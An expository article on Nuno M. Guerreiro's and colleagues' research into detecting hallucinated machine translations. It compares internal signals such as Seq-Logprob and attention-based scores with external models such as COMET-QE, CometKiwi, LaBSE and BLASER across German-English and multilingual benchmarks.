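# Nuno M. Guerreiro on internal and external signals for detecting hallucinated translations

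## Hallucinated translations and the first comparison of detectors, August 2022

Nuno M. Guerreiro is a natural language processing researcher who studies how machine translation fails and how to judge translations automatically. Much of his work concerns hallucinated translations, which are outputs whose content is detached from the source sentence rather than bad translations of it. They are rare and often perfectly fluent, so someone who cannot read the source language is unlikely to spot one. Guerreiro and his co-authors have repeatedly compared two kinds of evidence that software can use to detect them. The first is information the translation model already computes while translating, such as the probability of each word. The second is a score from a separate model that takes the source and the finished translation as input.

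Guerreiro was a doctoral student of André Martins at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon when this work began. In July 2023 he joined the translation company Unbabel as a research scientist. His thesis is titled *Towards Reliable and Transparent Models of Language*. By late 2025 he had moved to Sword Health, where he worked with Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) on *MindEval*, a benchmark for mental-health chatbots.

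### How a translation model writes a sentence

The translation systems are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the source sentence into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The decoder then writes the translation from left to right, one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already written. A search procedure adds a probable token to the translation, and the process repeats until it adds the token that marks the end.

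At every step the decoder also computes cross-attention weights, which sum to one and determine how much each source token contributes to the next word. When the decoder writes "dog", one would expect much of the weight to be on "Hund", though real attention maps are often less neat.

This procedure does not force the output to depend on the source. The decoder also conditions on the words it has already written, and after "The staff were very" it can continue fluently with hardly any information from the German. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies that linked hallucinations to a small contribution from the source and heavy reliance on the words already written.

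### What counts as a hallucination

Before 2022, researchers used "hallucination" in several overlapping senses. Some counted a translation as hallucinated if a tiny change to the source, such as one extra word at the start, made the output change completely. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, separated these hallucinations from "natural" ones, which occur on unmodified input, and divided the natural ones into detached and oscillatory. In their example of a detached hallucination, a German sentence about the intensity of inspections came out as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

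Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, took over this division and refined it. Their test is detachment from the source, and they distinguish three types:

- A fully detached hallucination has no relation to the source. A German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows on the view and breathing deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
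- A strongly detached hallucination keeps some scrap of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm turned into a statement that a hotel lies in the centre of Stockholm, near the station.
- An oscillatory hallucination contains erroneous repetition, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

The middle type was new. The annotations showed that a large share of fluent hallucinations keep part of their source, whereas earlier work had assumed that they bear no relation to it.

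Other serious errors fall outside the definition. A translation that leaves out half the sentence is incomplete, and one that gets a name or date wrong may be dangerous in practice, but both are failed attempts at translating the source. This distinction matters because some detectors that do well on ordinary errors do badly on hallucinations.

### Internal, external and reference-based detectors

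An internal detector, which Guerreiro also calls "model-based", uses only the translation model's own token probabilities, attention weights, or results from running it again. It needs access to the model's inner workings but no second model or extra training data. An external detector passes the source and the translation to a separately trained model, such as one that predicts translation quality. This adds a model to deploy and maintain, but the detector can score translations from a system whose inner workings are inaccessible.

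Reference-based methods compare the translation with a human one. A system in live use has no human translation available, so Guerreiro, Voita and Martins included these methods only as an upper bound on what the others might achieve.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold beyond which a translation is flagged. Two measures recur throughout this literature. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen other translation. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The false-positive rate at 90% recall, which is closer to practical use, is the share of other translations a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, so lower is better. A detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other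 because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the false-positive rate is measured at a single, rather permissive one.

### The German-English test set

Because hallucinations are rare, earlier studies had mostly provoked them by corrupting the training data, disturbing the input, or testing a model on a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. They had often used automatic detectors to count the hallucinations, without checking whether those detectors worked on ordinary translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins wanted to study the hallucinations a model produces unprovoked, on clean text similar to its training data.

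They trained a small Transformer, with about 77 million parameters, to translate German into English. They trained it on two thirds of the 5.8 million sentence pairs from the 2018 WMT translation competition. They then filtered badly matched pairs out of the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences for the model to translate.

The team could not read all 1.3 million translations to find a few hundred bad ones, so they used the detectors under test to choose which to annotate. For each method, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and sampled another 250 from the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations). Pooling these gave 3,415 sentences for annotation. Hallucinations that every method missed were unlikely to be included, and the effect of this selection became an issue once later studies chose sentences differently.

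Two professional translators, whom the team had selected with a test and trained in three one-hour sessions, labelled the translations.

| Label | Translations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 |
| Other errors | 1,073 |
| Fully detached | 118 |
| Strongly detached | 90 |
| Oscillatory | 86 |

Of the translations that at least one detector had flagged, 60% were fine and only 294, about 9%, were hallucinations. On a sample of 400 that both translators labelled, they agreed closely about full detachment (kappa 0.89) and oscillation (0.86), but much less about strong detachment (0.45). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The line between a bad translation and a strongly detached one is partly a matter of judgment, so any detector's score on that type is uncertain too.

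This was still a small set covering one well-resourced language pair. Chatterjee, Li and colleagues later assembled 350,959 annotated samples across 38 language pairs in *HAT*.

### The detectors under test

The simplest internal detector is Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability per token that the model gave its own translation. For a translation of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{Seq-Logprob} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_L}{L},$$

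where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the first token it wrote, $p_2$ the probability of the second, and so on, each computed from the source and the tokens already written. Suppose a model writes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms average about −0.14. Had the probabilities been 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the average would be about −1.24, and the translation would look much more suspect. Dividing by the length keeps long sentences from scoring badly merely because they contain more tokens. The model has already computed these probabilities in order to write the sentence, so the detector costs next to nothing.

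Two other internal detectors use cross-attention. Researchers had noticed that hallucinating models often put nearly all their attention on the token that marks the end of the source sentence, which carries no content. Attn-to-EOS measures the share of attention on that token. Attn-ign-SRC measures the proportion of source words that the model mostly ignores, defined as those whose total attention over the whole translation is below 0.2. When source and translation are about equally long, the average total is about 1, so these words receive less than about a fifth of the average.

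A fourth internal detector, MC-DSim, measures how much repeated translations of the same sentence disagree. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Leaving dropout on during translation makes the network slightly different on each pass. The team generated ten alternative translations of each source sentence this way and measured their average similarity to the original translation with METEOR, an automatic measure of text overlap. The detector treats low similarity as a sign of hallucination.

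The external detector of most interest was COMET-QE, a quality-estimation model that Rei, Stewart and colleagues described in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020). It uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to encode the source and the translation as vectors. A smaller network on top is trained to predict the score a human assessor would give. The original COMET also takes a human reference translation as input. For COMET-QE, Rei and colleagues removed that input and shrank the upper network accordingly. The two models had performed about equally well in general evaluations, which made COMET-QE the obvious candidate for catching very bad translations without a reference.

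The comparison also included purpose-built hallucination detectors. One flags translations that repeat a four-word sequence more often than the source does, and another flags any translation that the model produces for several different sources. Both keep only flagged translations that also rank among the worst 1% by a quality score. A third is a separate model trained on artificially corrupted translations to spot individual hallucinated words.

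### What the comparison found

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins judged each method by the 0.4% of translations it scored worst. Seq-Logprob did best among the methods that need no reference and about as well as COMET, which needs one. It did better than COMET on strongly detached hallucinations. The methods designed to detect hallucinations mostly did worse than Seq-Logprob, which is a by-product of ordinary translation. The repeated-phrase rule raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the oscillatory cases, and most of the word-level model's flags were correct.

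COMET-QE found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET or the simple internal measures. It missed almost all the fully detached ones, the most blatant kind, which several other methods caught easily. Yet it matched COMET on oscillatory hallucinations and ordinary translation errors, and most of the translations it flagged were wrong. It gave bad translations low scores but did not reserve its lowest scores for the worst of them, so ordinary errors crowded hallucinations out of the bottom 0.4%, which held only 5,000 sentences.

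Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took this as support for an explanation already in the literature. Quality-estimation models learn mostly from human scores of reasonably good translations. A fluent sentence about hotel staff, offered as the translation of a sentence about mobile phones, is unlike almost anything in that training data, so the model has had little chance to learn to give it the lowest possible score. The study did not test this explanation directly, for instance by retraining COMET-QE with worse examples, but the explanation fits what COMET-QE caught and missed. The result was also awkward for Unbabel, which had built COMET-QE and employed Martins.

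Because of this failure, COMET-QE also worked poorly as a filter on Seq-Logprob's alarms. When Guerreiro, Voita and Martins ignored alarms on translations that COMET-QE rated as acceptable, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had caught. Raunak and colleagues had combined signals in this way to avoid flagging good paraphrases, which are not hallucinations because a hallucination is by definition a bad translation. To miss as few hallucinations as possible, Guerreiro and his colleagues recommended flagging a translation if either method flags it, because COMET-QE is better at detecting oscillations and Seq-Logprob is better at detecting the rest.

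The two attention detectors performed unexpectedly differently, since their designers had meant both to find the same pattern. Nearly everything Attn-to-EOS flagged was a correct translation, so heavy attention on the end-of-sentence token is mostly harmless, contrary to what earlier papers had supposed. Attn-ign-SRC ranked second to Seq-Logprob, but it picked up a mix of things, including attention on punctuation and, in many cases, translations that left out part of the source. It was by far the best method for finding such omissions.

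Even so, the paper advises caution about Attn-ign-SRC. Using attention to detect hallucinations assumes that the weights show which source words the output depends on, and a long line of research disputes that. A word can receive a large weight but barely affect the output. Seq-Logprob also caught the great majority of the hallucinations that Attn-ign-SRC found, so there was little reason to rely on that assumption.

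In December 2022 Guerreiro and colleagues rescored these methods on the same 3,415 translations, this time with the two standard measures.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Attn-ign-SRC | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2% | 57.2% |

The AUROC column agrees with the August ranking. The other column differs slightly, with COMET-QE raising slightly fewer false alarms than Seq-Logprob at the permissive threshold. The most likely explanation is that COMET-QE gives most hallucinations fairly low scores but seldom the very lowest, so it seems to perform very poorly at a strict threshold and about average at a loose one.

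Neither detector is good in absolute terms. Catching 265 of the 294 hallucinations with Seq-Logprob would also mean flagging about 1,840 of the 3,121 other translations. These are unusually hard cases, since some detector had already flagged nearly all of them as suspicious. Seq-Logprob's performance also varied widely by type of hallucination, with an AUROC of 95.6% on fully detached hallucinations, 80.2% on strongly detached ones and 71.1% on oscillatory ones. The same December paper introduced Wass-Combo, a more elaborate attention detector, and compared it with LaBSE, a sentence-similarity model.

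As of 2022, the best evidence favoured an internal signal. That evidence came from a single small model translating between two languages with plentiful data, and the paper says that other languages, especially low-resource ones, needed testing before anyone could generalise. The benchmark *HalOmi* (2023) extended the testing to 18 language pairs.

### Detecting and then rewriting

MC-DSim was not the best detector, but it showed that hallucinations are mostly unstable. When the model runs again with dropout on, it tends to produce a quite different translation. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins asked whether some of these alternatives might be good translations, and built a repair method, DeHallucinator, on that idea. Seq-Logprob flags a suspicious translation, the model generates ten alternatives with dropout on, and a scoring method ranks them. The top-ranked alternative replaces the original.

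They tried both Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE for the ranking step. COMET-QE picked slightly better replacements than Seq-Logprob, even though it had performed poorly as a detector. Ranking involves choosing among ten translations of one sentence, several of them decent, which is much closer to what COMET-QE learned from human scores than detecting the few worst translations among more than a million.

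The team tried the method on 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged and had the output annotated under the same guidelines as before. With COMET-QE for ranking, the method raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85% and cut the hallucination rate to a third of its original level. Nearly all the initially correct translations stayed correct, so a false alarm does much less harm. It requires some extra computation but seldom spoils a sentence. The standard for "correct" was not especially high. One repaired sentence, about mobile phones that can do everything except the washing and vacuuming, ends with "everything except on laundry and dustproofing".

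A small random disturbance was usually enough to restore a proper translation, so the paper attributes most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep defect in the model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, and the paper suggests that these may have a more lasting cause. The 118 fully detached cases contained only 44 different sentences. The remark about the friendly staff, for example, was given as the translation of sentences about a view, a mobile phone and a camper van (in the last case with a clean and comfortable room added). Raunak and colleagues had suggested that such sentences are exact copies from the training data. Only 4 of the 44 were, but many of the others contained long stretches of text that occur often in that data.

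## December 2022: attention patterns, source contribution and sentence similarity

Two papers published within days of each other in December 2022 tried new detectors on the German-English test set. Guerreiro and colleagues looked for a sounder way to use cross-attention. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, asked how much they could do without any model besides the translation model. Seq-Logprob had done well in the August study, and they took this as a hint that translation models hold more usable information than existing detectors extracted. Elena Voita, who had also co-written the August study, worked this time with David Dale, Loïc Barrault and Marta Costa-jussà, all at Meta AI. Each group found an internal signal that improved on Seq-Logprob in some respects, but in both studies LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder,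 did better overall than any internal signal tested.

### Measuring how unusual the attention is

Earlier attention-based detectors looked for one particular pattern, such as ignored source words. Guerreiro and colleagues asked more generally whether the attention behind a translation resembles the attention behind good ones.

They took the cross-attention weights from the decoder's last layer and averaged them over its eight "heads", each of which has its own set of weights. This gives one row of weights per output token. They then averaged the rows to get the attention mass, which is one number for each source token. These numbers sum to one, so a source token with a mass of 0.3 received 30% of the attention over the whole translation.

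They compared two such profiles using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least work. If the profiles are two piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

Their simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures the distance from a perfectly even spread. Every move costs the same however far the mass travels, so the distance comes down to half the summed absolute difference:

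$$\text{Wass-to-Unif} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|,$$

where $n$ is the number of source tokens and $\pi_j$ is the mass on token $j$. With four source tokens, an even spread puts 0.25 on each. Masses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 are each off by 0.05, which gives a score of 0.1. Masses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 give a score of 0.6, because 60% of the mass would have to move. A high score means that the decoder kept returning to a few tokens, often punctuation or the end-of-sentence token.

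Good translations don't have perfectly even attention, so an even spread is a crude standard. Wass-to-Data compares each translation with real examples instead. Guerreiro and colleagues took the 250,000 held-out translations with the highest COMET scores and stored the attention mass of each. For a new translation, the detector draws up to 1,000 stored profiles from translations within 10% of its length, measures the distance to each, and averages the four smallest. An unusual but legitimate pattern can therefore pass if a few good translations share it.

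Here, the distance increases with how far mass has to move. It is the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of the two profiles. For example, if a good profile is 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, a profile with 0.85 on the last token and 0.05 on each of the others is 1.2 away from it. If the peak is on the second token instead, the distance is only 0.7. Wass-to-Unif is 0.6 for both peaked profiles.

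Without the length filter, Wass-to-Data's AUROC dropped from 84.2% to 80.7%. The filter helps most with oscillatory hallucinations, probably because a translation that repeats itself is too long for its source. Good translations of that length usually have longer sources, with attention spread over more tokens, so their attention profiles don't match. Choosing only good translations for the stored set made much less difference, since AUROC was still 83.3% with translations of any quality. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that the attention behind hallucinations differs from that behind most other translations, including incorrect ones.

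Wass-Combo runs the two detectors in sequence. If the Wass-to-Unif score is higher than 99.9% of the scores on held-out data, Wass-Combo rescales it to the Wass-to-Data range and uses it. Otherwise it uses the Wass-to-Data score. The stored profiles need no human labels, and the translation model has already computed the attention.

### Measuring how much the source contributes

Dale and colleagues measured the source's influence more directly with ALTI+, an attribution method that Javier Ferrando and colleagues had developed. ALTI+ rewrites each layer's output as a sum of vectors, one for each token of the source and of the translation so far, and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. It combines these contributions across layers to estimate what percentage of the influence on each output token came from the source. The detector averages that percentage over the translation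 and treats a low average as a sign of hallucination.

ALTI+ estimates how much a source word affects the output, while the attention detectors measure only how much attention it receives. Earlier studies had found low source contributions in artificially provoked hallucinations. Dale and colleagues were the first to check whether the same holds for hallucinations that a model produces by itself.

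### External models with different training

Their other idea was that quality estimation might be the wrong kind of external judgement. They tried three models with other training objectives.

LaBSE turns a sentence in any of its languages into a vector. The detection score is the cosine similarity between the source's vector and the translation's, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. LaBSE is trained to give a sentence's true translation a higher similarity than several wrong ones. The wrong ones are mostly fluent sentences that translate something else, so they resemble detached hallucinations. Quality-estimation models are trained on few such examples, since their training data consists mostly of scores given to reasonable translations.

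LASER also compares sentence vectors, but it was trained only to bring matching sentences together, not to rank a true translation above false ones. Its AUROC was 79.4%, compared with 83.0% for Seq-Logprob and 91.7% for LaBSE, so sentence similarity alone isn't enough to outperform Seq-Logprob. The training objective is a plausible reason for the gap between LASER and LaBSE, though the two models also differ in other ways.

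The third model performs natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Dale and colleagues called this detector XNLI, after the multilingual dataset used in its training. It multiplies the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source. As far as they knew, nobody had used such a model in machine translation before, and its AUROC of 90.9% surprised them. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so it separates good translations from fully detached ones well but grades severity poorly. It also flags many translations that leave out part of the source, as LaBSE does to a lesser extent, because a shortened translation does not entail everything in the original.

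Guerreiro and colleagues again used quality estimation, but with a newer model, CometKiwi, which had won every track of the 2022 WMT quality-estimation competition. Guerreiro co-authored CometKiwi, so he had a stake in both sides of this comparison. The model was trained on nearly a million human assessments, including the MLQE-PE dataset, which contains many poor translations and some hallucinations. Its AUROC was 87.0%, against 70.2% for COMET-QE. This fits the earlier explanation that COMET-QE's training data included too few terrible translations, though comparing two successive models is not a controlled test of the training data.

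### Overall results

Guerreiro and colleagues reported these figures for the 3,415 German-English translations:

| Detector | Type | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Internal | 83.40% | 59.02% |
| ALTI+ | Internal | 84.27% | 66.30% |
| Wass-Combo | Internal | 87.17% | 47.56% |
| CometKiwi | External | 86.96% | 53.61% |
| LaBSE | External | 91.72% | 26.91% |

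Wass-Combo is the best internal detector on both measures. ALTI+ has a slightly higher AUROC than Seq-Logprob but raises more false alarms at the permissive threshold. LaBSE is well ahead of everything else. (CometKiwi's false-positive rate is probably a mistake, for reasons given below.)

At 90% recall, each detector catches about 265 of the 294 hallucinations. LaBSE would also flag about 840 of the 3,121 other translations, so most of its flags would be false alarms. About 24% would be right, compared with about 15% for Wass-Combo and 13% for Seq-Logprob. Flagging translations at random would be right about 9% of the time, since that is the share of hallucinations in the set.

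Dale and colleagues reported this share directly, as 25.9% for LaBSE and 13.9% for Seq-Logprob. Their figures are slightly higher mainly because they counted 323 hallucinations. They also counted 29 fewer ordinary errors than Guerreiro and colleagues did, so they seem to have classed 29 borderline translations as hallucinations. Using 323 hallucinations with the false-positive rates in the table gives 25.9% and 13.7%, so the two papers agree closely.

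### Results by type of hallucination

Most of these detectors easily catch fully detached hallucinations. LaBSE catches 90% of them while flagging only 0.5% of other translations, and Seq-Logprob flags 4.6% at the same recall. ALTI+ does about as well as LaBSE. In Dale and colleagues' test, both had an AUROC of nearly 99%, and at 90% recall, 67% of ALTI+'s flags and 70% of LaBSE's were correct, compared with 31% of Seq-Logprob's. But CometKiwi has to flag 33.7% of other translations to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations, so the newer model still had some of COMET-QE's weakness on the most blatant cases.

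Wass-Combo misses one kind of hallucination within this type, where the model copies the German sentence instead of translating it. It misses these because the attention moves through the source word by word, as it does in a good translation. A simple check for identical text would catch these copies.

LaBSE detects strongly detached hallucinations best, with an AUROC of 89.7%, followed by CometKiwi at 81.8%, Seq-Logprob at 80.2% and Wass-Combo at 78.9%. ALTI+ averages over all output tokens, so well-supported tokens can offset invented ones in the same sentence. When Dale and colleagues plotted the scores, both ALTI+ and Seq-Logprob split strongly detached hallucinations into two groups, one resembling full hallucinations and the other resembling ordinary errors. Only LaBSE put full hallucinations, partial ones and everything else in a clear order. However, in the 2023 conference version,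 Dale and colleagues acknowledged that none of their methods separated partial hallucinations well from correct translations, and suggested looking for partial hallucinations token by token.

The order changes for oscillatory hallucinations. CometKiwi scores 93.0%, Wass-Combo 85.7%, LaBSE 84.6% and Seq-Logprob 71.1%. To catch 90% of them, CometKiwi flags 24% of other translations, Wass-Combo 41% and LaBSE 50%. A translation that repeats a phrase may still contain the right words, so its LaBSE vector can stay close to the source's. CometKiwi learned from human assessors, who mark such sentences down heavily. Wass-Combo's result comes from its Wass-to-Data half, which scores 87.8% alone, compared with 69.8% for Wass-to-Unif. Most of the cases it misses are mild, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design."

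The overall ranking of detectors therefore depends on the mix of hallucination types. In the German-English set, fully detached cases outnumber each of the other two types, which helps LaBSE and Seq-Logprob. A set of mostly repetitions would favour other detectors.

### Nepali and Romanian

No other collection of human-labelled hallucinations existed, so Guerreiro and colleagues inferred labels from MLQE-PE, in which three people had scored each translation from 1 to 100. They counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of the three gave it the lowest score. Among 7,000 translations for each language pair, they found 30 hallucinations from Nepali into English, nearly all oscillatory, and 237 from Romanian into English, nearly all fully detached.

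On Romanian, every detector did well. Seq-Logprob was the weakest of the established ones, with an AUROC of 92.0%, and Wass-Combo reached 98.8%. On Nepali, Seq-Logprob fell to 26.38%, far below chance. It ranked a hallucination as less suspicious than an ordinary translation roughly three times out of four, probably because a model that has written a phrase several times gives the next repetition a high probability. Attn-ign-SRC also scored far below chance, at 28.7%.

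Wass-Combo still did well on Nepali, with an AUROC of 90.2%, but LaBSE did better, with 92.3% and a false-positive rate of 20%, compared with 49% for Wass-Combo. On German oscillations, Wass-Combo had beaten LaBSE, but only by about one point of AUROC. CometKiwi scored 97.6%, but it had been trained on these same translations, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new text. The exact scores deserve little weight because there were only 30 cases and the labels record very low quality rather than detachment. Seq-Logprob's collapse is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and it shows that the simplest internal signal can point the wrong way.

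### CometKiwi's false-positive rate

The 53.61% for CometKiwi in the table above does not fit the results by type. Guerreiro and colleagues gave it false-positive rates of 23.80% for oscillatory hallucinations, 33.70% for fully detached ones and 42.98% for strongly detached ones. The threshold that catches 90% of the strongly detached cases also catches at least 90% of the other two types, which need only stricter thresholds, so it catches at least 90% of all hallucinations. The overall rate should therefore be no more than about 43%. It could be a few points higher if the tests by type counted hallucinations of the other types as "other translations", but it could not reach 53.61%. The figures for LaBSE, Seq-Logprob and Wass-Combo pass the same check.

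A later paper that Guerreiro co-authored gives a more plausible number. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) reported 35.15% for CometKiwi on the same data, with an identical AUROC of 86.96%, and 48.38% for Wass-Combo, close to its earlier figure. Neither paper mentions the conflict, so calling the first CometKiwi figure an error is an inference from the published numbers. The matching AUROC makes an error in that figure more likely than a change in CometKiwi's scores.

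The correction matters because Wass-Combo and CometKiwi are practically tied on AUROC. Guerreiro and colleagues had reported that Wass-Combo raised significantly fewer false alarms, but the later figures are about 1,510 for Wass-Combo and about 1,100 for CometKiwi, the external model. Wass-Combo was still the best internal detector on this test set, although it did much worse in the multilingual tests of 2023.

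### Choosing replacements

Dale and colleagues also returned to DeHallucinator, the repair method from August. They first compared ways of generating the alternative translations. Leaving dropout on, as Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had done, gave better results than random sampling or search procedures designed to produce varied output. Generating more than ten alternatives raised automatic quality scores further but took more computation.

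They then compared COMET-QE, ALTI+ and LaBSE for choosing among ten alternative translations. They drew 200 sentences at random from the test set, in proportions that roughly matched what the best detectors flag: 55% hallucinations, 25% other errors and 20% correct translations. Three members of the team labelled the original translations and the replacements in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They decided by majority and counted ties as hallucinations.

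By their labels, 53% of the original translations were hallucinations. Choosing replacements with COMET-QE or ALTI+ reduced this to 22%, and LaBSE reduced it to 16%, a statistically significant improvement over both. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 56% with LaBSE, 54% with COMET-QE and 49% with ALTI+. The two-point difference between LaBSE and COMET-QE could easily be due to chance. These shares are not comparable with the 85% correct in the August test, because that test's sample contained far more translations that were already fine.

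COMET-QE was again better at choosing replacement translations than at detecting hallucinations, while roughly the opposite was true of ALTI+. In automatic scoring, ALTI+ picked better replacements than COMET-QE for fully detached hallucinations but worse ones for milder errors, where all the candidates draw on the source and differ in other ways. Still, ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE did. Dale and colleagues thought this would be useful for languages that have no quality-estimation model, because a translation system could detect and replace many of its own hallucinations without an external model.

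## 2023: tests on more languages change the ranking

The 2022 rankings were based almost entirely on one small German-English model. In 2023 David Dale, Elena Voita and seven colleagues at Meta released *HalOmi*, an annotated benchmark of hallucinations and omissions in 18 translation directions. Its results changed much of the ranking. Wass-Combo, the best internal detector of 2022, did little better than guessing, and LaBSE was much less accurate outside the major languages.

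### The HalOmi benchmark

Ten of the 18 directions pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, for which training data is plentiful. Six pair English with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, for which training data is scarce. The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, a "zero-shot" pair, meaning that the translation model had trained on each language paired with English but never on the two paired with each other.

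The model was the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation system, with 600 million parameters. Dale's team wanted hallucinations that the model produced by itself, but a strong model produces few of them on clean text, so they added noisier text in most translation directions, mostly comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. They chose about a quarter of the sentences in each direction uniformly at random. They chose the rest using existing detectors, drawing some at random with a bias towards suspicious translations and taking others because they had the worst scores. Each direction had 144 to 197 translations.

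Two professional translators worked on each language, one labelling and the other reviewing. Both had passed a qualification test. They counted a word as hallucinated only if they could find no link to the source, not even a plausible guess at how a source word had led to it. Errors with such a link counted as mistranslations. The translators then graded each translation by how much of it was hallucinated: one or two words, at least three words, or nearly everything. The mildest grade has no counterpart in the German-English test set, where such a translation would probably have counted as an ordinary error.

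Because the labels are graded, the team extended AUROC to more than two classes:

$$\text{Score} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrongly ordered pairs}}{\text{pairs with different labels}}.$$

For example, three translations, one fully hallucinated, one partly hallucinated and one clean, form three pairs. A detector that ranks the partial hallucination as most suspect, then the full one, then the clean translation, orders two pairs correctly and scores 67%. With only two labels, the measure is the ordinary AUROC, and guessing still scores 50%.

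In some directions, as few as 3% of the translations, or about five sentences, contain a hallucination. Scores for single directions are therefore rough, and averages across directions are more reliable.

### Results by language

*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a detector that aligns words between source and translation, reprinted many of the HalOmi scores. The table combines its figures with the original ones. The three approximate values were calculated from the published averages for all directions and for the other groups.

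| Detector | Type | High-resource | Low-resource | All 18 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Internal | 88% | 70% | 79% |
| ALTI+ | Internal | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| Wass-Combo | Internal | 53% | 56% | 53% |
| COMET-QE | External | about 87% | 62% | 75% |
| LASER | External | about 84% | 65% | 75% |
| XNLI | External | about 82% | 48% | 67% |
| LaBSE | External | 89% | 66% | 78% |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | External | 89% | 79% | 83% |

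Dale's team called Seq-Logprob the most robust detector across directions. Its score was 18 points lower in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group, but its worst score in any direction was 59%, from Kashmiri into English, while ALTI+ ranged from 97% on English-German to 36% on English-Russian. Seq-Logprob may have been more stable partly because the team blocked NLLB from repeating any sequence of four tokens. This prevented the long loops on which Seq-Logprob had probably failed so badly in Nepali.

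Most external detectors dropped further. LaBSE lost 23 points and COMET-QE lost about 25. XNLI, which had surprised its proposers on German-English, fell to chance on average and to 35% for translation from English into Yoruba. The first version of *HalOmi*, dated May 2023, found internal methods noticeably better for low-resource languages.

The final version, from December, added BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model that predicts how similar in meaning a source and its translation are. It uses sentence vectors from an encoder that covers very many languages. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers tuned it on 123,400 human-scored translations in 62 language pairs. BLASER 2.0-QE matched the best detectors on high-resource languages and led by seven points on low-resource ones. Dale and several of his co-authors had also worked on the paper that introduced it, so they were partly testing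 their own model.

BLASER did not drop with the other external scores, which suggests that separate models are not inherently unsuited to low-resource languages. More likely, as Dale's team explained, the other models were trained on too little relevant data. An external model has to process both languages itself, whereas Seq-Logprob needs only the translation model's own uncertainty.

Coverage alone does not seem to be enough, though. The LASER version in this test came from work on low-resource languages and still averaged only 65% on them. Unlike LASER, BLASER was also trained on human judgements of meaning. The team credited the combination of this training and a massively multilingual encoder, but no experiment separated their effects. BLASER did less well from Yoruba into Spanish, where it scored 57% and ALTI+ scored 65%.

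The external models lead by more when omissions are counted as well as hallucinations. On this combined task, BLASER averaged 81%, LaBSE 75% and Seq-Logprob 67%. A translation model can leave out half a sentence and be confident about the half it translates, so low confidence is a poor sign of omission. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes using BLASER to pick out hallucinated translations as negative training examples for a language model.

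The ranking of the internal detectors also depends on whether the task is to flag a sentence or to find the hallucinated words in it. Dale's translators had marked individual hallucinated words, so the team could test both. At word level, ALTI+ averaged 78% and the token's log-probability 70%, whereas log-probability did better on whole sentences. Log-probabilities tended to be low at the start of a word or sentence, where a model is normally uncertain anyway.

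### Wass-Combo's failure on NLLB

Wass-Combo, which detects unusual distributions of attention over the source, had scored 87% on the German-English test set. On HalOmi, it averaged 53% and scored 36% on translations from English into Arabic.

Dale's team wrote their own implementation of the method, but any error in it appears too small to explain a drop of more than 30 points. On Guerreiro's data, their version of Wass-to-Unif, the half that measures distance from even attention, had the same AUROC as in the original paper. Wass-to-Data, which compares the attention with stored examples, and Wass-Combo scored about two points lower, probably because the stored examples differed.

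The change of languages can't explain the new ranking either. HalOmi also includes German to English, where Wass-Combo scored 65%, Seq-Logprob 90% and LaBSE 95%. The translation model, the text and the labelling scheme all differ between the two tests. The model is the most likely cause, because Wass-Combo relies on the model's attention.

The team found that most of NLLB's attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence token. Because this happened in every translation, the differences between good and bad translations might be too small to see. They therefore removed that token, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one and recomputed everything. Wass-to-Unif rose from 49% to 55% and Wass-Combo fell from 53% to 52%, so removing the token did not reveal a usable signal of hallucination.

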